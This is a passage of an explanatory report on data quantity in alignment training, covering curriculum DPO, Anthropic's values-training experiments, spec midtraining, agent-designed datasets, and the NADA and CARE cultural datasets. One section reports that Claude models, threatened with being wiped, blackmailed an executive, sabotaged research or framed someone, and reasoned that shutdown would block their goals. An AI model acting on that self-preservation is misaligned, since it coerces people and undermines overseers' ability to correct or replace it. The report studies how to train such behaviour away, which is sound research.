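Training then goes through three stages, from the easiest third of the pairs to the hardest. Each stage also starts with its easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. Half of the stage's pairs are available a quarter of the way through, and about 71% are available halfway through. After each stage, the newly trained model replaces the frozen copy that DPO uses as its reference.

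These are the average rates of harmful answers on three tests with unfamiliar requests:

| Training | Llama 3 8B, cleaned pairs | Qwen3 8B, cleaned pairs | Qwen3 8B, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, all data | 23.6% | 32.9% | 58.5% |
| Curriculum, half the data | 12.3% | 46.0% | 24.4% |
| Curriculum, three quarters | 10.3% | 16.1% | 20.8% |
| Curriculum, all data | 11.4% | 4.0% | 23.2% |

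Training on half the data with the curriculum beat training on all of it without the curriculum in two of the three cases. But the study didn't run ordinary DPO on half the data, so it isn't clear how much of the full set was redundant. The order also explains only part of the gain. In separate runs on Qwen with all the cleaned pairs, sorting them from easy to hard lowered the rate of harmful answers from 38% to 34%, while the complete method lowered it to 13%.

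The Qwen results with cleaned pairs suggest that data can be cut too far. With only half of the cleaned pairs, the curriculum left Qwen less safe than ordinary DPO did with all of them. Adding the other half removed most of the remaining harmful answers. Each figure in the table comes from a single run, and Qwen's results varied a lot between runs, but the drop from 46% to 4% is probably too large to be chance.

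## Three million tokens of ethical advice in Anthropic's Claude experiments

The safety datasets described so far mostly teach a model which requests to refuse. A model that works as an agent, reading email and using software on someone's behalf, can also do harm that nobody asked for. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train Anthropic's Claude models not to do such harm. Training on about 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. In another part of the study, though, more data kept helping.

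### Blackmail, sabotage and framing

Each test gives the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In the blackmail test, the model's goal is to serve American interests, and it can read and send email. It learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The model fails if it threatens to reveal the affair. In the other two tests, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

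*Teaching Claude why* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. The models often wrote in their reasoning that this was blackmail, then argued that being shut down would stop them from pursuing their goal.

Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in the safety training, which for Claude 4 was almost entirely chat without tool use. They think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, where an AI threatened with shutdown is usually a character in a drama. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

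### Correct behaviour with and without reasons

The researchers first tried training on scenes similar to the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of these scenes, then kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the model did nothing wrong. SFT on these transcripts lowered Sonnet 4's average misconduct rate on the three tests only from 22% to 15%.

Next they changed the answers. They generated new transcripts with an added instruction, for example to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training, so the model had to learn to behave this way unprompted. In one new transcript, a model has the chance to falsify performance data to win an unfair comparison with another system. It refuses, explains that this would be deceptive, and plans to argue openly that the comparison is unfair. The model also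 refused in the original transcripts, but with less attention to ethics.

Training on answers produced with the best instruction cut misconduct to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the runs with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results. This is good evidence that the reasons made the difference, since the scenes, correct behaviour and number of examples stayed much the same. The reasons appeared in the visible answer because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning.

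Increasing this kind of data from about 29 million tokens to 85 million also cut misconduct from about 3% to about 1%, and the researchers expect a larger set to lower it further.

### The difficult-advice dataset

A model trained on scenes so similar to the test may learn only how to behave in those scenes. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. Claude doesn't act on its own or use any tools.

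In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The current limit was set after an accident that cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers now move faster than staff can approve a response. Claude declines to choose a number. It asks whether anyone has fixed the cause of the accident, suggests automating only the steps that are easy to reverse, and points out that faster approval might solve the problem without giving the automated defences more authority.

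The researchers wrote the dataset in six steps, using Claude Sonnet 4 throughout:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should think and behave, into smaller sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Draft the user's prompt.
4. Review the prompt and improve it, for instance by making it sound more like a real person.
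5. Generate an answer, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Review the whole conversation against the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

Three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct to about 1%. Leaving out step 4 raised the rate to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, close to the 22% of the untrained model. The rewrite was therefore responsible for almost all of the benefit:

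Improvement with all six steps: 22 − 1 = 21 points

Improvement without the final rewrite: 22 − 19 = 3 points

This ablation is nearly a clean control, since only the answers changed. It also rules out a common explanation for the success of small datasets, that a stronger model wrote the answers, because Sonnet 4 wrote and revised the answers it was then trained on.

The model trained on advice also did better outside the three tests, with the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misbehaviour. It beat the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of test-like scenes. Anthropic also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, on test-like scenes. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenes.

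Anthropic also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of good values, because that model was also trained on scenes similar to the test.

### What the 28-fold saving compares

Kutasov and colleagues describe the advice dataset as 28 times more efficient. The figure seems to come from comparing it with the largest set of test-like scenes:

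85 million tokens / 3 million tokens = 28

The two sets differ in more than size. One shows an AI acting in a crisis, while the other shows it advising a person. The advice was also rewritten against the constitution, a step the researchers don't describe for the other set. The 28-fold figure therefore reflects the quality and relevance of the data as well as the quantity. To separate these effects, the researchers could have trained on 3 million tokens of test-like scenes with rewritten answers, or on several sizes of the advice dataset. Without a learning curve for the advice, 1 million tokens might also have been enough.

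The size of the saving also depends on the comparison. If the difference between 1% and 2% is within the margin of error, the 3% achieved with 29 million tokens may not be much worse than 1%. Compared with that 29-million-token dataset, the saving is about tenfold. The saving is also smaller when measured in examples instead of tokens. The test-like transcripts average about 3,000 tokens, so 85 million tokens is roughly 28,000 transcripts. The power-grid conversation, which the researchers picked at random, has about 1,200 tokens. If it is typical, the 3-million-token advice dataset has around 2,500 examples, about one eleventh as many.

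Even so, 2,500 examples of advice changed how a model acted when it was using tools and under threat. This is stronger evidence that a model learned a norm than most of the refusal experiments provide, because the test was a different kind of task from the training.

### Documents and stories, where more data helped

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model learns before it becomes an assistant. In synthetic document training, a language model writes text that resembles ordinary pretraining data, and developers continue pretraining a base model on that text. Some documents, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, discussed Claude's constitution. Others were stories about AI characters who behaved well. The researchers then ran SFT on each model with the same kind of general chat data.

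The first experiment used 14 million tokens of stories, which was enough to reduce misconduct significantly even though none were specifically about blackmail or similar temptations. A later set of about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) described a character's inner life as well as its actions as it set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the constitutional documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

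Larger mixes worked better. With more than 300 million tokens of documents and some stories, the blackmail rate fell from over 60% to 25%. A mix with more emphasis on stories lowered it from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest size tested. The smaller sets weren't random samples of the larger ones, which makes the trend less reliable, but the researchers doubt this had much effect.

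These results can't be compared directly with the 1% from the advice dataset, because they measure only blackmail and the models started with much higher rates. Even so, a model trained on 100 times as much text still blackmailed in a quarter of its tests.

A likely reason is that advice can bring out ethical knowledge the model already has, while the documents must teach it a constitution it has never seen and change its expectations about AI characters. Fine-tuning on a few examples is a poor way to teach new facts, and these experiments suggest that question-and-answer data is too. When the researchers rewrote the documents as questions and answers containing the same information, the models recalled the constitution less accurately and made up more details.

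Models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often, so the models had done more than memorise the text. However, they answered differently when asked what Claude believed than when asked what they themselves believed. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap. A model can therefore describe what Claude is supposed to value without fully adopting those values.

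### Whether the improvement survives reinforcement learning

Later fine-tuning can erode refusals, so Kutasov and colleagues checked whether the effects of values training would survive reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only general SFT. The other three were first pretrained further on constitutional documents. Of these, one then had general SFT, one was trained on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour, and one was trained on answers about the model's values. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning.

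The better-aligned versions kept their lead throughout, and all of them went on improving. But this was a fairly easy test, since the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. It didn't cover long training to maximise scores on coding tasks, where a model might learn that cheating raises its score. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to prevent that.

Results from OpenAI are less encouraging. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model similar in size to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles about well-behaved AI. A second copy was trained on documents about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first copy did best and the second worst. On tests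 of agents, the three were about equally well aligned on average. The first copy behaved better than the second on a blackmail test but worse on a test of concern for human well-being.

This doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, because OpenAI used one kind of fictional scenario instead of documents about a constitution, and left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Together, the studies suggest that documents are more useful when later training also rewards good behaviour.

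This later training can benefit from variety as well as quantity. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more complicated instructions to chat-based reinforcement learning tasks, without changing the users' requests. The tools were never useful, but a mix that included the modified tasks improved the model's behaviour in the agent tests faster than the plain chat tasks did.

The researchers list several other limits. They worked mostly with small and medium-sized Claude models, don't fully understand why the methods work, and can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. Other developers, with different models and training methods, may not get the same results.

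### Model Spec Midtraining

Training examples might teach a model more if documents have first taught it the reasons behind its values. *Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li, Wichers and colleagues, tests this idea. Anthropic also published it in May 2026. A model spec is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave, such as Claude's constitution. Midtraining means continued pretraining, here on documents about the spec.

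In one experiment, one model is trained on documents that connect a liking for cream cheese with affordability, and another on documents that connect it with America. Both are then fine-tuned on the same answers favouring cream cheese. If the method works, the first model should come to value affordability more generally, and the second should become more pro-American.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on six models. They checked whether documents and examples together had more effect than the sum of their separate effects. This was clearly true in six of the twelve comparisons, marginally true in one and not established in the other five.

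They also tested the trained models that Li, Wichers and colleagues had released, using scenarios of agent misconduct like those in the Claude study. Both versions of each model had the same 9,963 fine-tuning examples:

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen 2.5 32B | Misconduct, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 67% | 51% |
| Examples only | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 3% | 11% |

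The documents made the examples far more effective with Qwen 2.5 but added little with Qwen3. Since the number of examples stayed the same, the comparison doesn't measure how many examples the documents could replace. A developer would need to fine-tune on several smaller sets of examples, with and without the documents, to measure that.

A small number of bad examples can undo much of the benefit. When Baines and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 with the answers reversed in 2% of the examples, or about 200, misconduct rose from 6% to 31%, still below the 65% without the documents. With 20% reversed, the rate reached 67%, the same as before any of this training.

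The effect was even stronger in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter that shares out the work fairly or choose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues trained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, mixed with an equal amount of general text.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest. In test cases where the charter favored a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones in which the cheapest crew was chosen even though the charter favored another, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

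The documents were also a weak substitute for fine-tuning examples. Two of the charter's seven deciding rules appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning. The documents raised the larger model's rate of following these two rules from 19% to 53%, and the smaller model's from 26% to 37%. Both models followed the other five rules, which had fine-tuning examples, almost perfectly with or without the documents. Most of these results come from a single training run and an artificial task, but they suggest a developer should still include examples of every rule that matters.

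### Short training runs designed by AI agents

People designed all the datasets above, even when language models wrote the text. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the design work to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents couldn't use answers from a stronger model, so most of their methods trained the small model partly on its own output.

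The table shows the typical amount of training data for each failure and the result of the best method. "Gap closed" is the share of the distance between the original score and a perfect one, combined across several tests:

| Failure | Median examples | Gap closed by best method |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | about 300 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 350 | 57% |
| Deception | 430–470 | 82% |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 430–470 | 26% |
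| Power seeking | 430–470 | 41% |
| Jailbreaks | 900 | 67% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 1,000 | 96% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 1,490 | 79% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 2,010 | 39% |
| Hallucination | 2,800 | 40% |

The medians cover all the methods that the agents tried, so the best method may have used more or less data. For most failures, the better methods didn't use more data. Power seeking was the clearest exception, with an average of 286 examples in the worst tenth of methods and 530 in the best tenth. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that the methods also differed in other ways, so adding data to a given method might still help.

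The training method may have mattered more. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, agents restricted to plain SFT closed at most 6% of the gap, whatever data they chose. When they could also use self-distillation, which trains a model to match its own predictions under better conditions, they closed 18.7%, and with no restrictions they closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from one search on one small model.

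In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best dataset had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Chen, Wen and Kirchner contrast the 2,400 examples with the roughly 300,000 preference pairs used for Tülu 3 and the more than 1.4 million human comparisons used for Llama 2.

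That contrast exaggerates the reduction in data. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already had some supervised training on alignment data, and the new examples only had to correct ten known failures. Sonnet 5 also tried more than 50 datasets and chose the best using the same audit that produced the 65% score. In an earlier test, agents that optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 71% of the gap on it but made almost no progress on two others. The audit of Opus 4.8 was much broader, but a new test would better show what the model had learned from the 2,400 examples, especially after further reinforcement learning, which the study didn't try.

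## An Islamic ethical framework taught with 2,800 expert examples

Most of the datasets so far taught norms that few people dispute, such as not helping burglars or blackmailing the boss. In September 2026, Sencar and colleagues published a test of more contested norms. They built NADA (Normative Alignment Data), a set of Arabic and English examples for training a model to answer in line with Islamic ethics, theology and law. They added its 2,782 example answers to a training set about a thousand times larger. In a blind comparison, experts preferred the resulting model's answer in 51.3% of judgements and the original model's in 14.4%.

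### Following a framework or matching a population

NADA teaches what follows from a body of principles rather than what Muslims on average believe. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish these aims in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. A model can reflect a chosen perspective, such as an ethical framework, or it can match a population by giving each answer about as often as the people in that population do. Under an ethical framework, a hard moral question may have only one faithful answer, even if the population is divided over it.

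On inheritance, for example, the Quran gives a son two shares for every one given to a daughter. Yet in Pew Research Center's surveys for *The World's Muslims*, 88% of Muslims in Turkey said that sons and daughters should inherit equally, as did 76% in Indonesia but only 15% in Morocco and in Tunisia. A model matched to the views of Turkish Muslims would usually favour equal shares, while one matched to those of Moroccan Muslims usually wouldn't. A model that follows the framework would start from the verse and scholars' interpretations of it, whatever the user's country.

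Whether a model should match a population's views or follow an ethical framework affects how much data a developer needs. To match a population, the developer has to know how opinion splits on each question, and even 100 people's answers leave a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. With a framework, one careful answer per question may be enough if the experts can agree on it. NADA's experts dropped a small number of questions because they couldn't agree on an answer.

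The framework sets standards for answers rather than listing rulings. Answers should be accurate, draw on the relevant Islamic sources and keep facts apart from moral judgements. Where scholars disagree, an answer should distinguish a consensus from a majority or minority view. It needn't prescribe anything if the tradition leaves the matter to personal choice, and it may point out that a question assumes a particular idea of rights or harm.

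### How seven experts made the data

The seven experts worked for about a year in three teams, each led by a scholar with more than 15 years of academic experience. They typed questions into a platform that showed answers from three models, then rated each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept a question only if at least one answer was unacceptable. Sometimes they began with a distinction they wanted models to respect, then wrote a question to test whether the models did.

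This filter probably makes each example more useful than a random user question. But a question passed the filter if even one of the three models answered it badly, so some examples may teach the trained model things it could already do.

For the questions they kept, the experts wrote answers, revised a model's answers, adapted material from outside sources or accepted a model's answers unchanged. The unchanged answers number 543 (19.5%), and nearly all came from Team 2, which took 47% of its answers from models. The dataset is therefore more accurately called "expert-approved" than "expert-written". A language model then tidied the grammar and translated the examples, and the experts checked 50 translations from each team's work.

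The preference pairs took almost no extra effort because the platform had already logged the unacceptable answers. The researchers paired each one with the expert's answer or with an acceptable answer from another model, which produced 5,386 pairs from 2,243 questions.

The 2,782 SFT examples cover 2,546 different questions. Theology and religion account for 42.1% of the questions, politics and society for 16.1%, medical ethics for 10.4%, and women's rights and gender for another 10.4%. Only 79 questions are about economics and finance, where Islamic law has detailed rules.

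### What expert answers cost

Sencar and colleagues paid the experts per example but don't report the rate. Published prices are for simpler work. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites estimates of $0.50 to $1 for a human-written SFT example and $0.67 for a preference label. A scholar who checks sources and writes several paragraphs will cost much more. Suppose that each answer takes an hour at $50:

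Ordinary annotation: 2,782 × $1 = $2,782

Scholars: 2,782 × $50 = $139,100

The second figure is only an illustration, but it shows why the number of examples matters much more here than in STAR-1, where a language model wrote the answers.

Whether human data is worth its price depends on the task. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine-made preference data at equal budgets, estimating that a preference pair costs about $1.30 from a crowd worker and one or two cents from a machine. The machine-made data did at least as well at every matched budget, though its benefit levelled off after a few hundred dollars. Human data overtook it on general helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of three base models, and never overtook it on summarising.

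These were general tasks, and a language model judged the results. NADA's experts worked on questions that at least one model had got wrong, so replacing their answers with machine-made ones would be riskier. It would be cheaper to have models draft the answers and experts choose among them, much as Team 2 did for almost half of its examples.

### One example in a thousand

The researchers started with a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 that had already had continued pretraining on 50 billion tokens, 60% Arabic and 40% English. They then used the training recipe from Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Fanar 2.0*, a report on Qatar's Arabic-English AI system. With NADA included, this meant SFT on about 2.94 million examples, followed by DPO on about 195,000 pairs:

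NADA's share of the SFT data: 2,782 / 2,940,000 = about 0.1%

NADA's share of the preference pairs: 5,386 / 195,000 = about 2.8%

Training made one pass through the SFT data in batches of 128 examples, so roughly one batch in eight contained a NADA example.

The team trained three models: a baseline without NADA, one with NADA's SFT examples, and one with both the SFT examples and the preference pairs. The baseline had probably seen related material, because the recipe in *Fanar 2.0* includes machine-made examples about religious traditions, family values and social norms. The comparison therefore seems to measure what expert examples add to machine-made data on similar subjects, which makes the result more impressive. For the same reason, 2,782 may understate how many examples of this kind the model needed.

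For the test, each team leader wrote 50 new questions, this time without checking whether models failed on them. All three leaders then compared the models' answers to all 150 questions without knowing which model had written which. These are the results for the baseline and the model with NADA's SFT examples:

| Test questions from | Baseline better | NADA model better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
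| Team 1 | 6.7% | 80.0% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Team 2 | 20.7% | 33.3% | 30.7% | 15.3% |
| Team 3 | 16.0% | 40.7% | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| All | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |

The gain was large on Team 1's questions and too small on Team 2's to rule out chance. The number of training questions doesn't explain the difference, since Team 2 supplied 837 and Team 3 only 413. Team 2's reliance on model-written answers might explain it, because those answers would have taught the model less that was new. Team 2's training questions were also more repetitive. This explanation is a guess, because the teams also differed in subject matter, and most of Team 3's test questions were closer to another team's training questions than to its own.

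Training on NADA did little harm to general ability. On twelve standard tests in Arabic and English, no score fell by more than 1.3 points.

### The smaller gain from preference pairs

Adding the preference pairs made much less difference. In a direct comparison, the judges preferred the model trained with the pairs 28.0% of the time, preferred the model trained without them 20.9% of the time, and called a tie 36.4% of the time. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.166).

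The pairs may even have made some answers worse. The model with pairs won 45.8% of judgements against the baseline, while the model without them won 51.3%. On questions where the model without pairs had given a better answer than the baseline, one judge often ruled that the model with pairs and the baseline had both failed.

One likely reason for the small gain is that the pairs repeated much of the SFT data. The better answer came from an expert in 91% of the pairs, and SFT had probably already used most of those answers, so the pairs mainly added examples of what to avoid. Other studies are more favourable to preference data. *Balancing the Budget* recommends spending most of an annotation budget on preference data after some initial SFT, and preference data outperformed SFT in the CARE experiments on culture. Since NADA's pairs were nearly free, even a small gain could be worthwhile.

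### Judges who had defined the framework

The three judges had helped define the framework, written the test questions and led the teams that wrote the training answers. They were well qualified to judge whether an answer followed the framework, but they may have favoured answers that sounded like their own, even without knowing which model wrote them.

They often disagreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

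κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between judges was 0.142 across all comparisons, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the baseline against the SFT model it was 0.183, which means that two judges gave the same verdict about 46% of the time, compared with 34% expected by chance. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, two people reached 0.58 on a similar measure when judging general helpfulness, but only 0.21 when judging summaries.

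Sencar and colleagues reply that judges can disagree about individual answers and still agree about which model is better overall. Their results support this, since each judge preferred the NADA model at least twice as often as the baseline. Part of the disagreement was about strictness. Team 1's leader judged that both answers failed in 32% of cases, compared with about 6% for the other two leaders. Still, if the people who defined a framework can't agree on which answers follow it, other annotators will probably struggle to produce consistent examples.

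The researchers also checked whether the judges favoured the trained models on their own team's questions. Team 1's leader did choose them more often on those questions, but the other two leaders chose them less often, so the researchers found no consistent bias. This check has a weakness. All three judges strongly preferred the NADA model on Team 1's questions, which raises the "other teams" average for the leaders of Teams 2 and 3. It is fairer to compare the judges on the same questions. The table shows how often each one preferred the NADA model to the baseline:

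| Test questions from | Team 1's leader | Team 2's leader | Team 3's leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 64% | 94% | 82% |
| Team 2 | 18% | 44% | 38% |
| Team 3 | 24% | 36% | 62% |

Team 3's leader chose the NADA model much more often on Team 3's questions than the other judges did, which could be a sign of bias. But this can't explain the main result, because the NADA model still wins by about 49% to 15% when all leaders' judgements on their own team's questions are left out.

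Length is a more serious problem. The NADA model's answers averaged 340 words and the baseline's 152, and the longer the NADA model's answer was relative to the baseline's, the more likely it was to win. The researchers note that answers under the framework need context and competing scholarly views, which take space, but they accept that they can't separate the effect of this content from a simple preference for long answers. One way to separate them would be to train another model on the same questions, with equally detailed answers written by a general-purpose model. If the newly trained model did as well as the NADA model, the experts' knowledge of the framework would have added little.

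The test questions were also similar to the training questions. The researchers used a language model to score how similar each test question was to its nearest training question, on a scale where unrelated questions score about 0. The median was 0.45, only slightly below the 0.50 between training questions. Six of the 150 test questions closely rephrased a training question, but removing them would lower the NADA model's win rate by at most two points.

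The evaluation therefore shows that the model can handle new questions on subjects it was trained on. An out-of-distribution test might ask the model to draft a loan agreement or help plan a funeral, and check whether it applies the framework unprompted. The test should also include questions where the framework is irrelevant. The experts noticed that models sometimes framed general questions in Islamic terms, which is this dataset's equivalent of over-refusal, but they didn't count how often each model did so.

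### How such a small share could have an effect

It may seem surprising that 0.1% of the training examples changed the answers, because small shares can fail completely when the aim is to teach facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary pretraining text. When biographies made up 20% of the mix, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Above 30%, it began to learn them. They propose that a small model has limited capacity and uses it where it improves prediction most. Larger models need a smaller share, so these thresholds don't carry over to a 4-billion-parameter model, but they show that repetition can't always make up for a small share.

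NADA probably worked because it taught the model a way of answering and relied on knowledge the model already had. The standard tests fit this explanation. After training on NADA's SFT examples, the model scored 74.0% on a test of Islamic knowledge, compared with 74.2% for the baseline. The superficial alignment hypothesis would predict the same. But nobody repeated the experiment without the 50 billion tokens of Arabic and English text, so it isn't clear how much the result depended on them.

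Other work suggests that the best share of value and safety examples depends on what they teach. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, varied safety data from 0% to 60% of a fixed-size SFT set. Resistance to jailbreaks improved little beyond a share of about 5%. How well the model followed a written constitution hardly changed with the share and depended more on pretraining. Zeng and Mai (2026), in *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, mixed moral judgements into general training data for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A share of about 10% worked best, but the differences were modest.

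Sencar and colleagues trained on either all of NADA's SFT examples or none of them, and had no larger expert dataset for comparison. Their experiment shows that 2,782 examples have an effect, but 500 might have done nearly as well, or 10,000 much better. Testing other sizes would take a lot of compute, because each one would require repeating SFT on almost 3 million examples. Fine-tuning the finished baseline on subsets of NADA would take less, but the researchers avoided a separate stage like this because it would give the new examples too much weight.

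## Native judgements on Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture in CARE

NADA's experts could consult written sources, but much of what makes an answer fit a culture, such as how firmly a guest should refuse a second helping, is harder to look up. A developer has to ask people who grew up in that culture. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) had native speakers rate models' answers to cultural questions, then trained models on the ratings. Training on 644 to 1,513 preference pairs per language raised every model's average score, usually by more than training on general preference data did. Some of the gains were tiny, especially for the model that had the least cultural knowledge before training.

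### How nine people rated 31,700 answers

Nine native speakers built the dataset: two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese. They filtered questions from existing instruction datasets and cultural knowledge bases. These sources had little about social norms or everyday life, so native speakers studying abroad wrote 646 new questions. They looked for ideas in social media posts about culture shock.

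The 3,490 questions fall into five categories:

| Category | What it covers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | Things specific to the culture | 1,458 |
| Opinion | Subjective views of those things | 538 |
| Social norms | How people deal with one another | 457 |
| Commonsense | Daily life that locals take for granted | 414 |
| Literacy | Language, proverbs and slang | 623 |

Entities and literacy make up 60% of the questions and social norms only 13%, so CARE is more about cultural knowledge than about values.

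Guo and colleagues put each question to nine models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o. The annotators ranked the answers and rated each from 1 to 10 for how well it fitted the culture, which produced about 31,700 rated answers. The researchers set aside 150 questions per language for testing, which left 1,513 Chinese, 644 Arabic and 757 Japanese questions for training. They made one preference pair per question from the best and worst answers, so about seven of every nine ratings went unused.

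Nine more native speakers rated a sample of the answers, and their agreement with the original ratings was between 0.84 and 0.92 on Krippendorff's alpha. NADA's judges reached only 0.142 on kappa, a similar measure, but their task was harder because they compared two versions of the same model, while CARE's annotators rated answers from models of very different ability. The high agreement also doesn't show that two people can represent the whole Arab world.

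### Cultural pairs against general ones

The main experiment used DPO on four models already trained as assistants: Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10 against a human reference answer, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' ratings.

The rival datasets were translations of two English preference sets, OpenOrca and UltraFeedback, which are about truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness in general. These are the average scores on each culture's test questions, asked in its own language:

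| Culture and model | Before | OpenOrca | UltraFeedback | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Gemma | 6.49 | 6.26 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
| Chinese, Qwen | 7.29 | 7.43 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
| Chinese, Llama | 3.78 | 3.26 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Chinese, Mistral | 3.53 | 3.48 | 3.31 | 3.61 |
| Arab, Gemma | 5.33 | 5.56 | 5.77 | 5.85 |
| Arab, Qwen | 4.62 | 4.88 | 4.85 | 5.06 |
| Arab, Llama | 3.30 | 3.46 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
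| Arab, Mistral | 2.11 | 2.07 | 2.22 | 2.39 |
| Japanese, Gemma | 5.09 | 5.06 | – | 5.28 |
| Japanese, Qwen | 3.78 | 3.65 | – | 3.98 |
| Japanese, Llama | 2.63 | 2.55 | – | 3.11 |
| Japanese, Mistral | 2.34 | 1.75 | – | 2.35 |

CARE did better in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The exception is Llama on Arab culture, where UltraFeedback scored 0.01 points higher. Several of the wins are too small to mean much, such as Qwen's 7.61 against 7.55 on Chinese culture.

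Guo and colleagues describe the general datasets as 3 to 17 times larger. That is true for Arabic and Japanese but not for Chinese:

Japanese, OpenOrca: 12,900 / 757 = 17.0

Arabic, OpenOrca: 2,100 / 644 = 3.3

Chinese, OpenOrca: 2,000 / 1,513 = 1.3

Chinese, UltraFeedback: 1,700 / 1,513 = 1.1

CARE's advantage over UltraFeedback was clearest in Chinese, where the two sets were almost the same size. In Arabic, UltraFeedback had three times as many pairs as CARE and produced about three quarters of CARE's average gain. Much of CARE's gain in Arabic may therefore have come from practice at giving good answers in the language, whatever the subject.

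Native speakers judged CARE's answers in the original language, while the general pairs are translated from machine-generated English data, so the sets differ in more than subject. A better control would be native speakers' ratings of Arabic answers to questions unrelated to culture.

### Ratings, reference answers and prompts

SFT on CARE's questions and reference answers worked much worse than DPO. It lowered the average score in seven of the twelve combinations of model and culture. Qwen's score on Chinese culture fell from 7.29 to 5.40, and Gemma's on Japanese culture fell from 5.09 to 3.49. But in the NADA experiment, SFT produced nearly all of the gain.

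One possible reason is that the NADA team mixed its examples into millions of others, while Guo and colleagues fine-tuned finished assistants on a small set alone. DPO and SFT also used different answers. DPO used the top-rated of nine models' answers, many of them probably from much larger models, while SFT used the reference answers. SFT on the top-rated answers would show whether the method or the answers made the difference.

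Human ratings also cost far more than automatic ones. CARE compares DPO on the human ratings with MAPO, a method that takes its preferences from the model itself. DPO with the human ratings scored higher in nine of the twelve combinations, but on average by only about 0.1 points. Llama did better with MAPO on Arab and Japanese culture.

Guo and colleagues also asked models that had not been trained on CARE to reason step by step or to play a role. In five of the twelve combinations, the better of these two prompts scored higher than the CARE-trained model did without a special prompt. Qwen scored 7.94 on Chinese culture with the role-play prompt, and CARE training did not raise that score. A developer with a strong model should probably try prompts before paying annotators.

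### Between 380 and 1,513 Chinese pairs

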